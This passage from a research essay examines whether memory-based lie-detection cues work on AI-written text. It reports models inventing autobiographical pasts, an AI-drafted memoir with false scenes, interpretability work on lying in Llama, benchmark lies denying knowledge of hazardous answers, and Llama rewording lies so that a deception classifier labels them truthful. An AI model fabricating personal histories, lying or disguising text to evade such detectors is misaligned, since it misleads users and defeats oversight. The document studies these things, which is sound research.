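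Chen then varied the instructions. With a plain assistant prompt, the model still invented a past on 22% of turns, so it was not merely playing an assigned role. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated rule did not remove the behaviour. An earlier attempt had found a rate of about zero because the users in those dialogues sought support from the model without inviting it to talk about itself.

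Chen does not name the reasoning model or give the number of turns, so 40% is a poor estimate of how often models in general do this. The controls are more informative than the rate because they show that everything that made the breakup more or less likely to appear was in the prompt. Yet a rater who thought a person wrote the reply would credit it for details such as a named relative, a setting, and feelings about both.

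Chen considers these inventions deceptive in themselves because a model has no autobiography. That doesn't follow if a lie requires an author who represents the statement as false. The invented past appeared about as often in the working text as in the replies, but this doesn't show whether the working text presented it as invented. Without evidence that it did, the invented past is confabulation rather than a lie.

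A model can also confabulate about a real person's life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) reports on a book of 366 daily anecdotes from her own life, which she had OpenAI models draft in July and August 2025. The models' documented inputs were a template, two example days containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A year later, an AI auditor compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, a large collection of Renze's writing and talks, and other records. Renze ruled on four disputed facts.

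| Verdict | What the auditor found | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 scenes, 354 (96.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.4% to 98.1%) failed verification. A scene that failed could still be true, since nobody keeps a record of everything that happens to them. But some were clearly false, and several falsehoods recurred: children Renze does not have, ocean voyages she did not make, and a car accident in adulthood. She had been in a serious car accident as a teenager, and one of the 12 verified scenes describes it.

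The "weak" entries are the most difficult for memory cues because they put real employers and colleagues into scenes that the records do not support. A reader who checked the employer would gain confidence in the rest. In one entry, Renze works 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. She did work there, but her records do not include that figure. Most disagreements between raters in the audit were over whether such an entry is "weak" or "unverified".

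Because an AI system assigned the verdicts, Renze had two raters from a different model family each re-rate a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original verdicts on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases. High agreement is easy to reach when almost nothing is verified, and agreement on the four-way verdict was only fair to moderate. Different models can also make the same mistakes, and no human independently rated a sample. The audit also covers only one life. Still, the main result would hold even if many of the verdicts were wrong.

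Renze also repeated the generation for 60 of the days with newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, given the original inputs, produced 120 entries with no verified scenes. GPT-5.4 then wrote entries for the same days with extracts from Renze's records in its context window and an instruction to use only what they supported. The details began to match Renze's life once the model had records of it, but only 10 of the 60 scenes passed. This comparison is close to the test of changing what the author has to go on, although the extracts and the instruction were added together.

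### Public events

The 12 verified scenes in the original book must have drawn on information about Renze's life. Most concern her public career, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee or the company reaching 100 million users, or stories she has told publicly for years. Renze could not establish whether the model got these facts from its training text or from something in the conversation, but it could have learned facts of this kind from other people's reports during training.

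Suppose a hotel fire was in the news for weeks. A model trained on the coverage may give the time of the alarm, the floor where the fire started, and the story of a guest who climbed down on knotted sheets. If the fire had started on another floor, the reports would have named that floor, and the model would probably name it too. These details depend on the event, unlike the model's "I slept like a baby." Premise 5 still holds because the model was not at the fire. But the narrower version of premise 3 requires only a record of the particular event, and there is one in this case.

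But a fact that hundreds of articles repeat is much more likely to affect the parameters than one that a single guest told a local paper. Where there are few reports, the model can fill in details from accounts of other fires, real and fictional. Many novels, for example, mention the smell of smoke in a corridor. The sensory details that reality monitoring counts are therefore the ones least likely to come from this fire. Any that do come from it originate in a witness's memory, so if the model writes "I could smell the smoke", there may have been smoke, but the model didn't smell it.

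Dishonest accounts can also draw on the record. A model that gives a false account of how the fire started can still include the knotted sheets. That detail may show that the model had information about the fire, which a reader can confirm by looking up the coverage, but it is weak evidence about whether the rest of the account is honest.

### The claim that truth and fiction come from one process

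A broader argument is that a model has no separate way of producing true statements. The same token-by-token loop produces statements about Renze's real job and her imaginary children. A human liar, unlike a truth teller, has to invent a substitute for a memory. If a model does the same thing in both cases, it seems no cue of any kind could distinguish its true statements from its false ones.

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow defended a version of this view in 2024. They object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that a sound process went wrong, when the same process also produces the true statements. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care what the truth is. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

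They argue that models are indifferent to truth whether or not they have intentions. If a model has no intentions, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, they must reflect what its developers built it for, which is to produce text like a human's, and such text need not be true. They add, more tentatively, that a model may be trying to mislead its readers about what it is, by seeming to be a speaker with beliefs.

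DeVilling attributes the indifference to the later stage of training, in which raters' preference for confident answers teaches a model to sound reliable even when it has no basis for its answer. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that only an agent can be indifferent, so a language model can't be indifferent any more than a mathematical function can.

The main question in assessing a cue is whether anything in the model's processing differs between true and false statements. The purpose of the model's training doesn't settle this. Most text that mentions Australia's capital names Canberra, so encoding the right answer helps a network predict text. A model could therefore carry information about which of its statements are true even if it has no concern for truth.

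### Different internal states behind the same process

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked it factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, with or without an instruction to lie. A model computes each token in a series of layers, and researchers can read off which token a middle layer favours. When the model was about to lie, its middle and late layers favoured "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting markers between the question and the reply, before it had written a word.

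The researchers then switched off parts of the network to see which ones the model used to lie. At those markers, the model combined the subject of the question with the instruction to lie, and the researchers did not find the same pattern when it told the truth. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Switching off 12 of them reduced lying to the level of the model's ordinary errors, on questions that it usually answered correctly when asked directly. In one example, the model was told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos. It described a line cook from New Orleans known for jambalaya, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

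So the internal computations can differ even when the model runs the same loop of computing and picking tokens. It is less clear that these computations are specific to lying. The prompts told the model to give false answers, and some of the 12 heads may just carry out that instruction. As with the hotel review, the user who asked for the falsehood isn't deceived by it.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used lies that are harder to identify from their wording. They come from a benchmark that pressured models to deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, after establishing which answers the models knew. "I do not know the answer" is therefore a lie in reply to some questions and honest in reply to others.

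To find an internal difference, the researchers used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded facts about real places. They placed the same denials after every question and averaged the model's internal state over the words of the denial. They call the difference between the two averages a knowledge direction. The further a new denial's internal state is towards the "known" side, the more likely it should be that the denial is a lie.

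They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Because a random direction can beat 0.5 by luck, they also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. In the table, each model's replies all have the same wording, except Gemma's, which share only their opening sentence.

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Value that 97.5% of random directions stayed below |
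|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, barely separated them on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, so even the clear separations may partly reflect differences between the questions rather than the information the model had about them. Random directions reached 0.73 on Llama, which suggests that such differences exist.

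Other internal detectors have similar limits. *The Geometry of Lies* also tested directions derived from having the model play honest and deceptive characters. One flagged 88% of Llama's lies on the hazardous questions, but also 95% of its honest denials, so it was mostly detecting the words "I do not know". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes detectors that confuse lying with negation, and others that fail on new types of lie, particularly when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone. The evidence is good enough to conclude that something inside a model sometimes differs between its lies and its honest statements, but it does not yet provide a dependable lie detector.

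### Why the difference may not reach the wording

A forensic rater sees only the text, not the model's internal states. At every step, the model reduces a state of thousands of numbers to one token, and very different states can lead to the same token. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Any cue computed from that sentence has the same value for all 190 replies, so among them its likelihood ratio is 1 and its AUROC is 0.5. The sentence does not preserve the difference that the knowledge direction picked up.

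Across the benchmark's whole set of hazardous questions, Llama denied knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies, but in only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. Sorting the replies by whether they contain a denial therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 from the text alone. The cue works this well because the benchmark drew out lies in a way that made nearly all of them denials. In a collection where models lie by claiming knowledge they do not have, a denial would instead suggest that the reply is honest.

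Training can also remove signs of uncertainty from the text. DeVilling imagines a model that gives a 60% probability to the answer that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, then states it without qualification. If raters prefer answers without hedges, training on their ratings teaches the model to write this way. Different ratings could teach it to put "I think" before its less certain answers, and the phrase would then indicate lower confidence.

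An internal difference can therefore affect the wording, depending on the model, its training and the prompt. But there is no reason to expect it to affect the features that memory cues measure. For example, if a model represents the pool as closed but writes that it is open, that mismatch does not make it leave out sensory details such as the smell of chlorine.

### Human recall is also constructive

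People partly reconstruct events when they recall them, so the contrast between a person who retrieves a memory and a model that makes something up is too simple. *When remembering gets it wrong* (Bensusan, 2025) describes what people retrieve as almost always incomplete, and often padded with presumptions and attempts to fill gaps. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis argued in 2007 that people recall the past and imagine the future through many of the same processes, by recombining elements of earlier experiences. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian went further in 2016, concluding that "to remember, it turns out, is just to imagine the past" (quoted in Hutto, *Re-Imagining Episodic Remembering Without Episodic Memory*).

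If this is right, people also produce true and false accounts of the past by much the same process, so the one-process argument would rule out memory cues for human witnesses too. But those cues do help raters tell people's true accounts from false ones, and at least some of that success very likely comes from memory. A shared process is therefore not enough to make the cues useless.

The guest's memory is constructive, but the night in the hotel is still one of its inputs. She may get the colour of the curtains wrong and fill in a conversation from what people usually say, but she mentions the dark lamp because the lamp was dark. Philosophers disagree about whether remembering requires a trace left by the original experience. Causal theories of memory require one, while theories like Michaelian's require only that a properly working system constructs an episode from the person's own past.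 But a system that would construct the same night whatever had happened could not be working properly, and its output would not be evidence of what happened.

Memory cues therefore require the details to depend on the event, regardless of how many processes produce the text. A product could have one module for facts and another for fiction, and the fact module's details about a stay that nobody recorded would still be guesses. A single model that writes both true and false reviews can reproduce the dark lamp accurately if it has the diary.

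A detail that depends on the event is evidence about the event, but it is evidence about honesty only if it depends on the event more in honest accounts than in lies. People and models differ most in this respect. A model given only a bare prompt has no record of the event for either kind of account, and a model given the diary has the same record for both. The theories behind CBCA and reality monitoring therefore predict no difference between honest and deceptive accounts in either case.

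### Context windows and memory stores

Some researchers think that a model has something like episodic memory for the contents of its context window. If they are right, premise 5 may be out of date. The best evidence comes from *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with human readers of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The 97 readers had finished the novel within the previous 30 days, while two Llama models had the whole text in their context windows. Readers and models both received pairs of 50-word passages and had to identify which came earlier in the book.

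Both people and the models did better the further apart the passages were, and the models reached at least 70% accuracy on distant pairs. When the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, the models did about as well, so they were not working out the order from the plot. In each model, a single attention head recovered a kind of time stamp for the passage. When the researchers removed that signal, accuracy fell to near chance.

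This parallels human memory for when things happened, but the models tracked the order of the text. Neither they nor the readers saw the murder. The readers could remember the experience of reading about it, and the closest thing the models had was processing the text. If a guest's diary describes Sunday before Saturday, this kind of signal gives the order of the entries, and the model has to work out the order of the days from their content. Pink and colleagues also point out a difference that matters for reality monitoring, which is that a model has nearly lossless access to what is in its context window, while people lose much of what they experience.

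Those who doubt that a context window is enough often point out that its contents are lost when it closes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models as "memory-less between calls" because their output depends only on their input. *Noosemia* (2025) accepts the window as a kind of short-term memory but finds no true memory structures in current architectures. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) doubts that longer windows could make a separate episodic memory unnecessary, since decades of experience would not fit and models may continue to perform worse when their windows are very full.

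Developers have responded by adding stores of saved notes. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), another survey, compares a model's parameters to the neocortex and argues that episodic information needs an additional mechanism, like the hippocampus. Such stores could be seen as the beginning of an episodic memory. *Position* (2025) argues that long-running agents need this kind of memory, lists five properties of it, and finds that existing work covers only parts of the list.

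The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, considered a person's awareness of remembering an essential part of it. *Memory GAPS* (2024) asks whether his framework can be applied to language models. Nobody knows how to establish such awareness in a machine, but memory cues don't require it, because they need details that depend on the event, and a memory store can provide those without awareness.

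A store can also supply details from the wrong event. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that agents typically retrieve notes by similarity of meaning, which does not by itself capture what caused what, and that repeated summarising can distort an agent's history. Suppose the hotel's booking assistant keeps notes on guests' complaints, and a manager asks it what went wrong in room 12. The search may bring up a note about a dark lamp in room 21. The assistant's report would then be false, even though a guest did experience the complication it describes. A rater could easily score the report as an account from memory, but anyone who opened the note, or the execution record if the assistant had acted on the complaint, would see the room number.

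## Step three: see what memory cues do when a model writes or rewrites the account

A model trained on a great deal of human writing might imitate the way liars write, even without memories of its own. The obvious test is to have one model write honest and dishonest accounts of the same events. The earliest studies instead compared machine-written hotel reviews with human-written ones.

### Reviews by guests, crowd workers and ChatGPT

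The human reviews date from 2011, when Myle Ott and colleagues at Cornell University collected 400 real reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and recruited 400 people to write one fake review each. According to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, human judges did little better than chance at telling the real reviews from the fake ones, while a combination of two computer methods was right almost 90% of the time.

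Giorgi and colleagues added 400 ChatGPT reviews of the same 20 hotels. They used software to estimate 13 traits of each review's apparent author: age, gender, empathy, five personality traits, and five patterns of everyday language use. Then they trained classifiers on these 13 numbers to tell the groups apart.

They report the results as AUC, another name for AUROC. Here it is the chance that the classifier's scores put one review from each of two groups in the right order, so perfect separation gives 1. For two bell curves that are g standard deviations apart,

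AUC = Φ(g/√2)

Using this formula in reverse gives a rough g for each comparison.

| Groups compared | AUC | g | Who had stayed at the hotel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and guests | 0.966 | 2.58 | Only the guests |
| ChatGPT and crowd workers | 0.925 | 2.04 | Neither |
| Guests and crowd workers | 0.678 | 0.65 | Only the guests |

The high AUC of 0.966 seems to come mostly from differences between ChatGPT's writing and people's. The classifier did almost as well at separating ChatGPT from the crowd workers, who had not stayed at the hotels either. When both groups were human and differed in whether they had stayed, the AUC fell to 0.678.

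Confusing the two values of g would badly mislead a reader. If a reader starts out 50% sure that a review is genuine, and the review scores one standard deviation towards the "guest" side of the midpoint, a g of 2.58 would leave the reader 93% sure. With the g for human guests and human fakers, the reader would be only 66% sure.

Giorgi and colleagues note that ChatGPT's reviews resembled the crowd workers' fakes more than the guests' reviews on most traits. They suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a model wrote it. That is possible, but the resemblance could also come from the assignment, since ChatGPT and the crowd workers were both asked to write positive reviews.

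Their additional tests make the authorship explanation more likely. For each trait, they measured the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The gap in openness between ChatGPT's reviews and the guests' was 0.435, and it rose to 0.545 when they removed the penalties on repetition. For estimated age, the gap from the guests' reviews was 0.058 for GPT-4 and 0.380 for ChatGPT. None of these models had stayed in Chicago, so the changes in the gap reflect the model, its settings and how the researchers requested the reviews. GPT-4's reviews were also much shorter, which may have affected the estimates.

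### Descriptive writing in English and nine other languages

None of the 13 traits is a memory cue. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, came closer to measuring one when they used adjectives to measure how descriptive texts were. They compared ChatGPT's writing with people's in 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. ChatGPT's texts were more emotional, more descriptive, more analytic in style and harder to read, and classifiers identified the author correctly in 66% to 86% of cases.

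The differences between machine and human writing were the same in the headlines as in the reviews. A headline doesn't imply that its author stayed anywhere, so a missing hotel stay cannot explain the differences there. Whatever does explain them probably also explains the differences in the reviews.

Giorgi and colleagues summarise this work differently, describing ChatGPT's reviews as less descriptive than human lies. A larger study supports the finding that machine text is more descriptive. For *MAiDE-up*, Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) collected 10,000 reviews from Booking.com and had GPT-4 write another 10,000, spread evenly over ten languages. GPT-4's reviews had a higher proportion of adjectives than the real ones in eight languages. The real reviews had a higher proportion in German, and the difference in Korean was not significant.

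A forensic reader could take GPT-4's adjectives as evidence that a review is truthful or that it is deceptive. Reality monitoring treats sensory detail as a sign of memory, so a richly described room might count in a review's favour, but Ignat and colleagues, citing the same theory, call adjectives a marker of deceitful language. The adjectives may only reflect how GPT-4 writes about hotels in Italian or Turkish.

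The MAiDE-up examples show a contrast that the theory of memory cues would predict. One guest names a helpful receptionist, and another complains of mould in the bathroom and a smell of cigarettes. GPT-4's reviews praise the clean rooms and central location, or complain of bad service and below-average food. The nouns that helped a classifier recognise real reviews were also more varied, and included "slipper" and "laughs". Unlike the guests, who could remember a stay, GPT-4 had received a hotel's name, a city and a few sample reviews, so it had only a script to work from.

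So a rater who scored these examples for unusual or sensory details might correctly pick out the authors who had been to a hotel. This fits the narrower version of premise 3, that memory cues come from having a record of the particular event. But GPT-4 never had such a record, and the study cannot show whether its reviews would have contained fewer of these details when it lied than when it was honest.

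Ignat and colleagues' best classifier distinguished GPT-4's reviews from those of Booking.com customers with 94.8% accuracy, and with 76.6% accuracy when trained on only 200 reviews. Native speakers were right 71.5% of the time on the same task.

### The missing honest reviews

The hotel studies fill at most three of the four cells that a test of honesty needs.

| | Honest reviews | Deceptive reviews |
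|---|---|---|
| Human author | TripAdvisor and Booking.com guests | Crowd workers (in Ott's collection only) |
| Model as author | None | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

The empty cell leaves the effect of honesty on a model's writing unknown. Let each symbol below stand for a group's average score on some cue, such as the number of sensory details in a review. Then

M(fake) − H(honest) = [M(fake) − M(honest)] + [M(honest) − H(honest)]

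The left side is the gap the studies measured between fake machine reviews and honest human ones. The first bracket on the right is needed to judge a model's honesty. The second is the difference between a machine and a person who are both being honest. Without M(honest), nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each bracket.

For example, suppose guests' reviews average ten sensory details and ChatGPT's fake reviews average six. If ChatGPT's honest reviews also averaged six, counting sensory details would not help distinguish them from its fake ones. If they averaged ten, the whole gap would be due to honesty and none of it to authorship. If they averaged four, more details would suggest that a ChatGPT review was fake, which is the opposite of what the comparison with guests suggested.

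The crowd workers' reviews do not solve this problem. They show how honesty affects the cue in people and how a person's fake review differs from a machine's, but neither comparison includes an honest machine. Using them would require assuming that honesty changes a model's writing as much as it changes a person's, which the studies would need to test.

A guest with a real complaint might tell a chatbot what happened and post the review it writes. A classifier trained on MAiDE-up could well label that review fake. The same classifier would not have been trained to detect a false complaint that a hotel's rival wrote himself, since all the human reviews in its training data were supposed to be honest.

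### Whether a text can be inherently deceptive

Giorgi and colleagues, and Markowitz and colleagues, leave the cell empty because they regard machine text about personal experience as inherently deceptive. On that view, a model cannot write an honest first-person hotel review.

The view has some merit, since people who choose a room by such a review are misled if nobody stayed there. A definition of deception based on its effect on the audience would not require intent.

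Others make intention central. Black argues in *Can AI Lie?* (2024) that the capacity to engage consciously in falsehood still separates people from chatbots. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025) points out that measures against misinformation often assume an intentional communicator, so they fit poorly when false output does not come from belief, persuasion or an attempt to manipulate. Markowitz and colleagues moved their wording slightly in this direction. The title of the journal version, as listed on Stanford Social Media Lab's *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* page, contrasts "inherently false" AI communication with "intentionally false" human communication.

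Calling a model's first-person reviews "inherently deceptive" makes deception depend on who wrote the text, which is a problem for someone choosing a cue. If every such review is deceptive by definition, then a detector of machine authorship is also a detector of deception, and we learn nothing new about lying from its accuracy. The detector would also classify a review that faithfully follows a guest's diary the same way as one that invents a theft.

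### People and models as judges

Trained classifiers can often recognise machine-written reviews, but readers without training do much worse. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon. ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half, after the researchers asked it for reviews that would pass for a customer's and include hints of remembered use. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the human reviews and 35.8% of the machine-written ones, so they tended to call a review real.

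Seven language models judged the same reviews and scored between 35.6% and 50%. They leaned even further towards calling reviews real, and together identified only 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 called every review real. ChatGPT o1 had written all the fakes, but judged them correctly only about 1% of the time. With only 50 reviews, small differences between the models mean little, but their general tendency to call reviews real is clear.

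The people and the models erred for different reasons. People were suspicious of glowing five-star reviews, so they rejected many real ones. The models tended to accept longer reviews, which made them more accurate on the human texts but less accurate on the fakes. Longer reviews may contain more details, so a judge who trusts them will sometimes trust details that a machine made up.

An earlier study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), looked more directly at what people take as signs of lived experience. Participants judged whether a human or an AI had written personal profiles for dating, job and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. They were more likely to believe a human had written a profile if it used the first person, mentioned family or dwelt on past events, but none of these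 features was significantly associated with either human or AI authorship. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor giving them immediate feedback helped much.

The models in that study are old, but the mistake doesn't depend on the quality of the model. People associate writing about a past with an author who has a past. A model produces such writing whenever the prompt or its training makes it likely, as the chatbots with invented childhoods did. Also, participants in both studies had to identify who or what wrote the text, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they could recognise a lie.

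### A model asked for honest and deceptive versions

Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, come closest to filling the empty cell. They had one small open model, Gemma 2 9B, write a truthful and a deceptive version of each text. The texts were reviews and opinions on sensitive subjects such as abortion, in five languages. The model also paraphrased existing human texts, with instructions to keep the truthful ones truthful and the deceptive ones deceptive.

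Gemma's truthful and deceptive texts differed more than human truths and lies usually do. In most of the human collections, no feature separated truth from lies by more than a moderate margin. In Gemma's texts, 20 features did so in at least one collection. The deceptive texts tended to have vaguer words, a more positive tone and more present-tense verbs, while the truthful ones tended to use longer sentences and the past tense and to express more negative emotion. Many of these differences match what researchers have reported about human liars.

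This is poor evidence that the cues carry over to machines, because the prompt told the model to apply the appropriate linguistic markers of truth and deception. Gemma was therefore producing the styles it associated with honest and dishonest writers. A model that conceals from a guest that the pool is closed has no such instruction and may write in its usual style.

The truthful versions weren't true either. Apart from some real hotel and food chains, the researchers invented the names of the things under review. Gemma had no record of a stay for either version, and often the hotel didn't exist. The versions differed in how the researchers asked Gemma to write them.

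Reality monitoring counts details of place and time. Of these, only spatial details passed the researchers' threshold for a clear difference, and only in one set of paraphrases. Differences in tone, readability and pronouns were more frequent. The researchers also gave Gemma's new reviews to their classifiers, which they had trained on human lies. Accuracy was mostly near or below the baseline, with Italian as an exception. What the classifiers had learned from people was therefore of little use on reviews, even when the model was deliberately writing deceptively.

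### Human statements in a model's words

In a different experiment, described in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had a model reword accounts by people who either remembered an event or did not. The accounts came from Hippocorpus, a collection of short autobiographical stories. Some writers described a memorable event from their own lives and summarised it. Others received only a summary and invented a story to go with it. The true accounts were therefore based on memory and the lies on someone else's summary, which is close to the situation that the Undeutsch hypothesis describes.

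The researchers trained a classifier on 4,542 of these statements. It classified 78% of 505 new statements correctly, with an AUC of 0.86. They then asked both people and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to reword a statement so that its classification would reverse, while keeping the same meaning and roughly the same length. Each could try up to ten times and saw the new classification after every attempt.

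To make the starting points comparable, the researchers used only statements that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. They discarded attempts that broke the length rules and excluded participants who failed attention checks. Independent raters checked whether the rewritten stories still fitted their summaries. Llama's rewrites fitted as well as the originals, but some of the human rewrites had drifted, so the researchers dropped the 70 worst. That left 278 statements rewritten by Llama and 223 by people. In a separate run, Llama paraphrased the statements once, with no mention of truth or deception.

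| Who rewrote the statement, and how | Lies that then passed as truthful | Truths that then passed as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama could make nearly any lie pass as truthful but could hardly ever make a truth pass as deceptive. People succeeded about half the time at each task. The researchers had expected people to be better at making truths pass as deceptive, but they had not expected the model to need fewer attempts overall.

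These numbers give a likelihood ratio for a "truthful" verdict. On the ordinary test statements, the classifier labeled 73% of the truths and 17% of the lies truthful, a ratio of 4.3, which would raise a 50% belief in a statement to 81%. After Llama's full set of attempts, it labeled 95.8% of the truths and 90.6% of the lies truthful, a ratio of 1.06, which would raise a 50% belief to only 51%. The verdict had become almost uninformative, even though the researchers had picked statements that were originally easy for the classifier.

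The AUC fell only to 0.77, compared with 0.59 after people rewrote the statements. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and although nearly all the lies scored above the cutoff for "truthful" after Llama's rewriting, many still scored lower than the truths. Someone who knew that a model had reworded every statement could therefore move the cutoff and recover part of the lost accuracy, but a reader with a single statement of unknown history wouldn't know where to put it.

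### Reality monitoring scores that rose either way

Pfründer and colleagues also measured how the wording changed. Their reality monitoring score is based on words for perception minus words for thinking because, in the theory, signs of reasoning suggest that an account was invented.

| Average change after rewriting | People, making lies seem true | People, making truths seem false | Llama, making lies seem true | Llama, making truths seem false |
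|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words for thinking | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| Reading difficulty in school grades | +4.03 | +1.95 | +7.13 | +8.95 |

People raised the reality monitoring score when they wanted to seem truthful and lowered it when they wanted to seem deceptive, in line with the theory. Llama raised it by about the same amount whether the goal was to seem truthful or deceptive.

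The score rose when Llama reworded invented stories, even though the writers had no memory of the events and rewording could not supply one. This is the clearest evidence so far that the cue can increase without a memory causing it. A rater who took the higher score as a sign of experience would be responding to the model's choice of words.

However, Llama's score may have risen mostly because it removed words for thinking, rather than because it added sights and sounds. If the score is simply the rate of sensory words minus the rate of words for thinking, that removal accounts for 2.32 of the 2.57-point increase in the rewritten truths. The theory treats words for thinking as a separate cue from sensory detail, and rewriting seems to have affected that cue more in this experiment.

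One invented story in the paper describes a breakfast with a niece and already includes sensory details such as waffles, blueberries, a blue sky and a slight breeze. Llama's first version kept nearly all of these details in smoother prose, with a "gentle breeze" and "lasting memories" at the end. The classifier's confidence that the story was a lie still fell from 84% to 50%.

### Explanations for the one-sided result

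Pfründer and colleagues think the model defaults to the truth because it has no good representation of how deceptive writing differs from honest writing. They suggest that training is partly responsible, because developers train models to be honest and in practice usually treat honesty as factual accuracy. A model trained this way might represent deception as stating falsehoods. The task ruled out changing the facts, so the model would then have had no way to make a true story seem like a lie.

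According to truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something arouses suspicion. The researchers also propose that lies were so easy to disguise because the classifier works similarly, labeling a statement truthful when it lacks suspicious features. Rewording a whole statement could remove many of those features at once, while making a truth look deceptive requires adding the right ones.

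A large part of the effect may come from Llama's ordinary style, which happens to fall on the "truthful" side of this classifier. Plain paraphrases, written with no attempt to deceive the classifier, made 35.4% of the lies pass, about two thirds of what Llama achieved on its first attempt to deceive it. The other 18.4 percentage points suggest that the instruction to make lies seem true also had some effect.

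Part of the drop for lies could be regression to the mean. The researchers selected statements with extreme scores, and reworded versions of such statements tend to score less extremely. But they selected the truths in the same way, and plain paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence in those by only about one percentage point, compared with 32 for the lies. Regression would pull both groups towards the middle, so something else must have pushed the scores towards "truthful".

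Pfründer and colleagues' explanation and the one based on style have different implications for the model. If Llama lacks a representation of deceptive writing, as Pfründer and colleagues suggest, a better model might acquire one and succeed in both directions. Papantoniou and colleagues' results are some evidence against the strong version of this explanation, because Gemma did produce different "truthful" and "deceptive" styles on request. Llama may have learned a stereotype of deceptive writing that doesn't match what this classifier learned from Hippocorpus, or it may not have applied the stereotype. Pfründer and colleagues also gave Llama no examples of successful rewrites, only the verdicts on its own attempts.

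There are good reasons to doubt how well the classifier represents deception. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.61 on four other collections of human truths and lies, including an extended version of Ott's hotel reviews. A classifier that had learned what lies have in common should have done better on them. It may have partly learned to distinguish Hippocorpus writers who told their own stories from those who filled out a summary. If so, Llama's rewritten lies passed because they resembled the first group's stories, which doesn't show that they resembled truthful accounts in general. The researchers acknowledge that the same doubt applies to the human participants' success.

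Llama is only one model, and not a recent one, but the researchers also tried Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Gemma's rewrites lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 46 percentage points on lies and 10 on truths, and Qwen's lowered it by 35 and 17. Like Llama, both were better at disguising lies than at making truths seem deceptive, but the gap was much smaller for Qwen. Llama's near-total failure to make truths seem deceptive may be particular to that model, or to that model with this classifier.

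### Whose honesty the remaining cues reflect

The plain paraphrases have an advantage over the hotel reviews, because the same model reworded honest and dishonest accounts under the same instruction. The classifier labeled 99.2% of the reworded truths as truthful, but only 35.4% of the reworded lies. The selection of easy statements makes this gap larger than it would be in an ordinary sample, but some of the difference between remembered and invented stories still survived the model's rewording.

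The surviving cues come from the person whose account was in the context window, as with a review written from a guest's diary. Llama paraphrased both kinds of story faithfully, and the comparison does not reflect any difference in Llama's honesty.

When a statement has been plainly paraphrased, a "deceptive" verdict is much more informative than a "truthful" one. The "deceptive" verdict applied to 64.6% of the lies and only 0.8% of the truths. The "truthful" verdict applied to 99.2% of the truths but also to 35.4% of the lies, a ratio of 2.8. Neither verdict was very informative when Llama was trying to reverse the verdicts. A reader seldom knows whether a statement was reworded with that aim, and Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translation or summarising might also turn a "deceptive" verdict into a "truthful" one.

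Suppose the guest whose bag was stolen types out what happened and has a chatbot tidy it up for her insurer. Any real signs of memory in the result come from her, but the chatbot may have removed some and added imitations that look just as convincing. The insurer would do better to ask for her original version.

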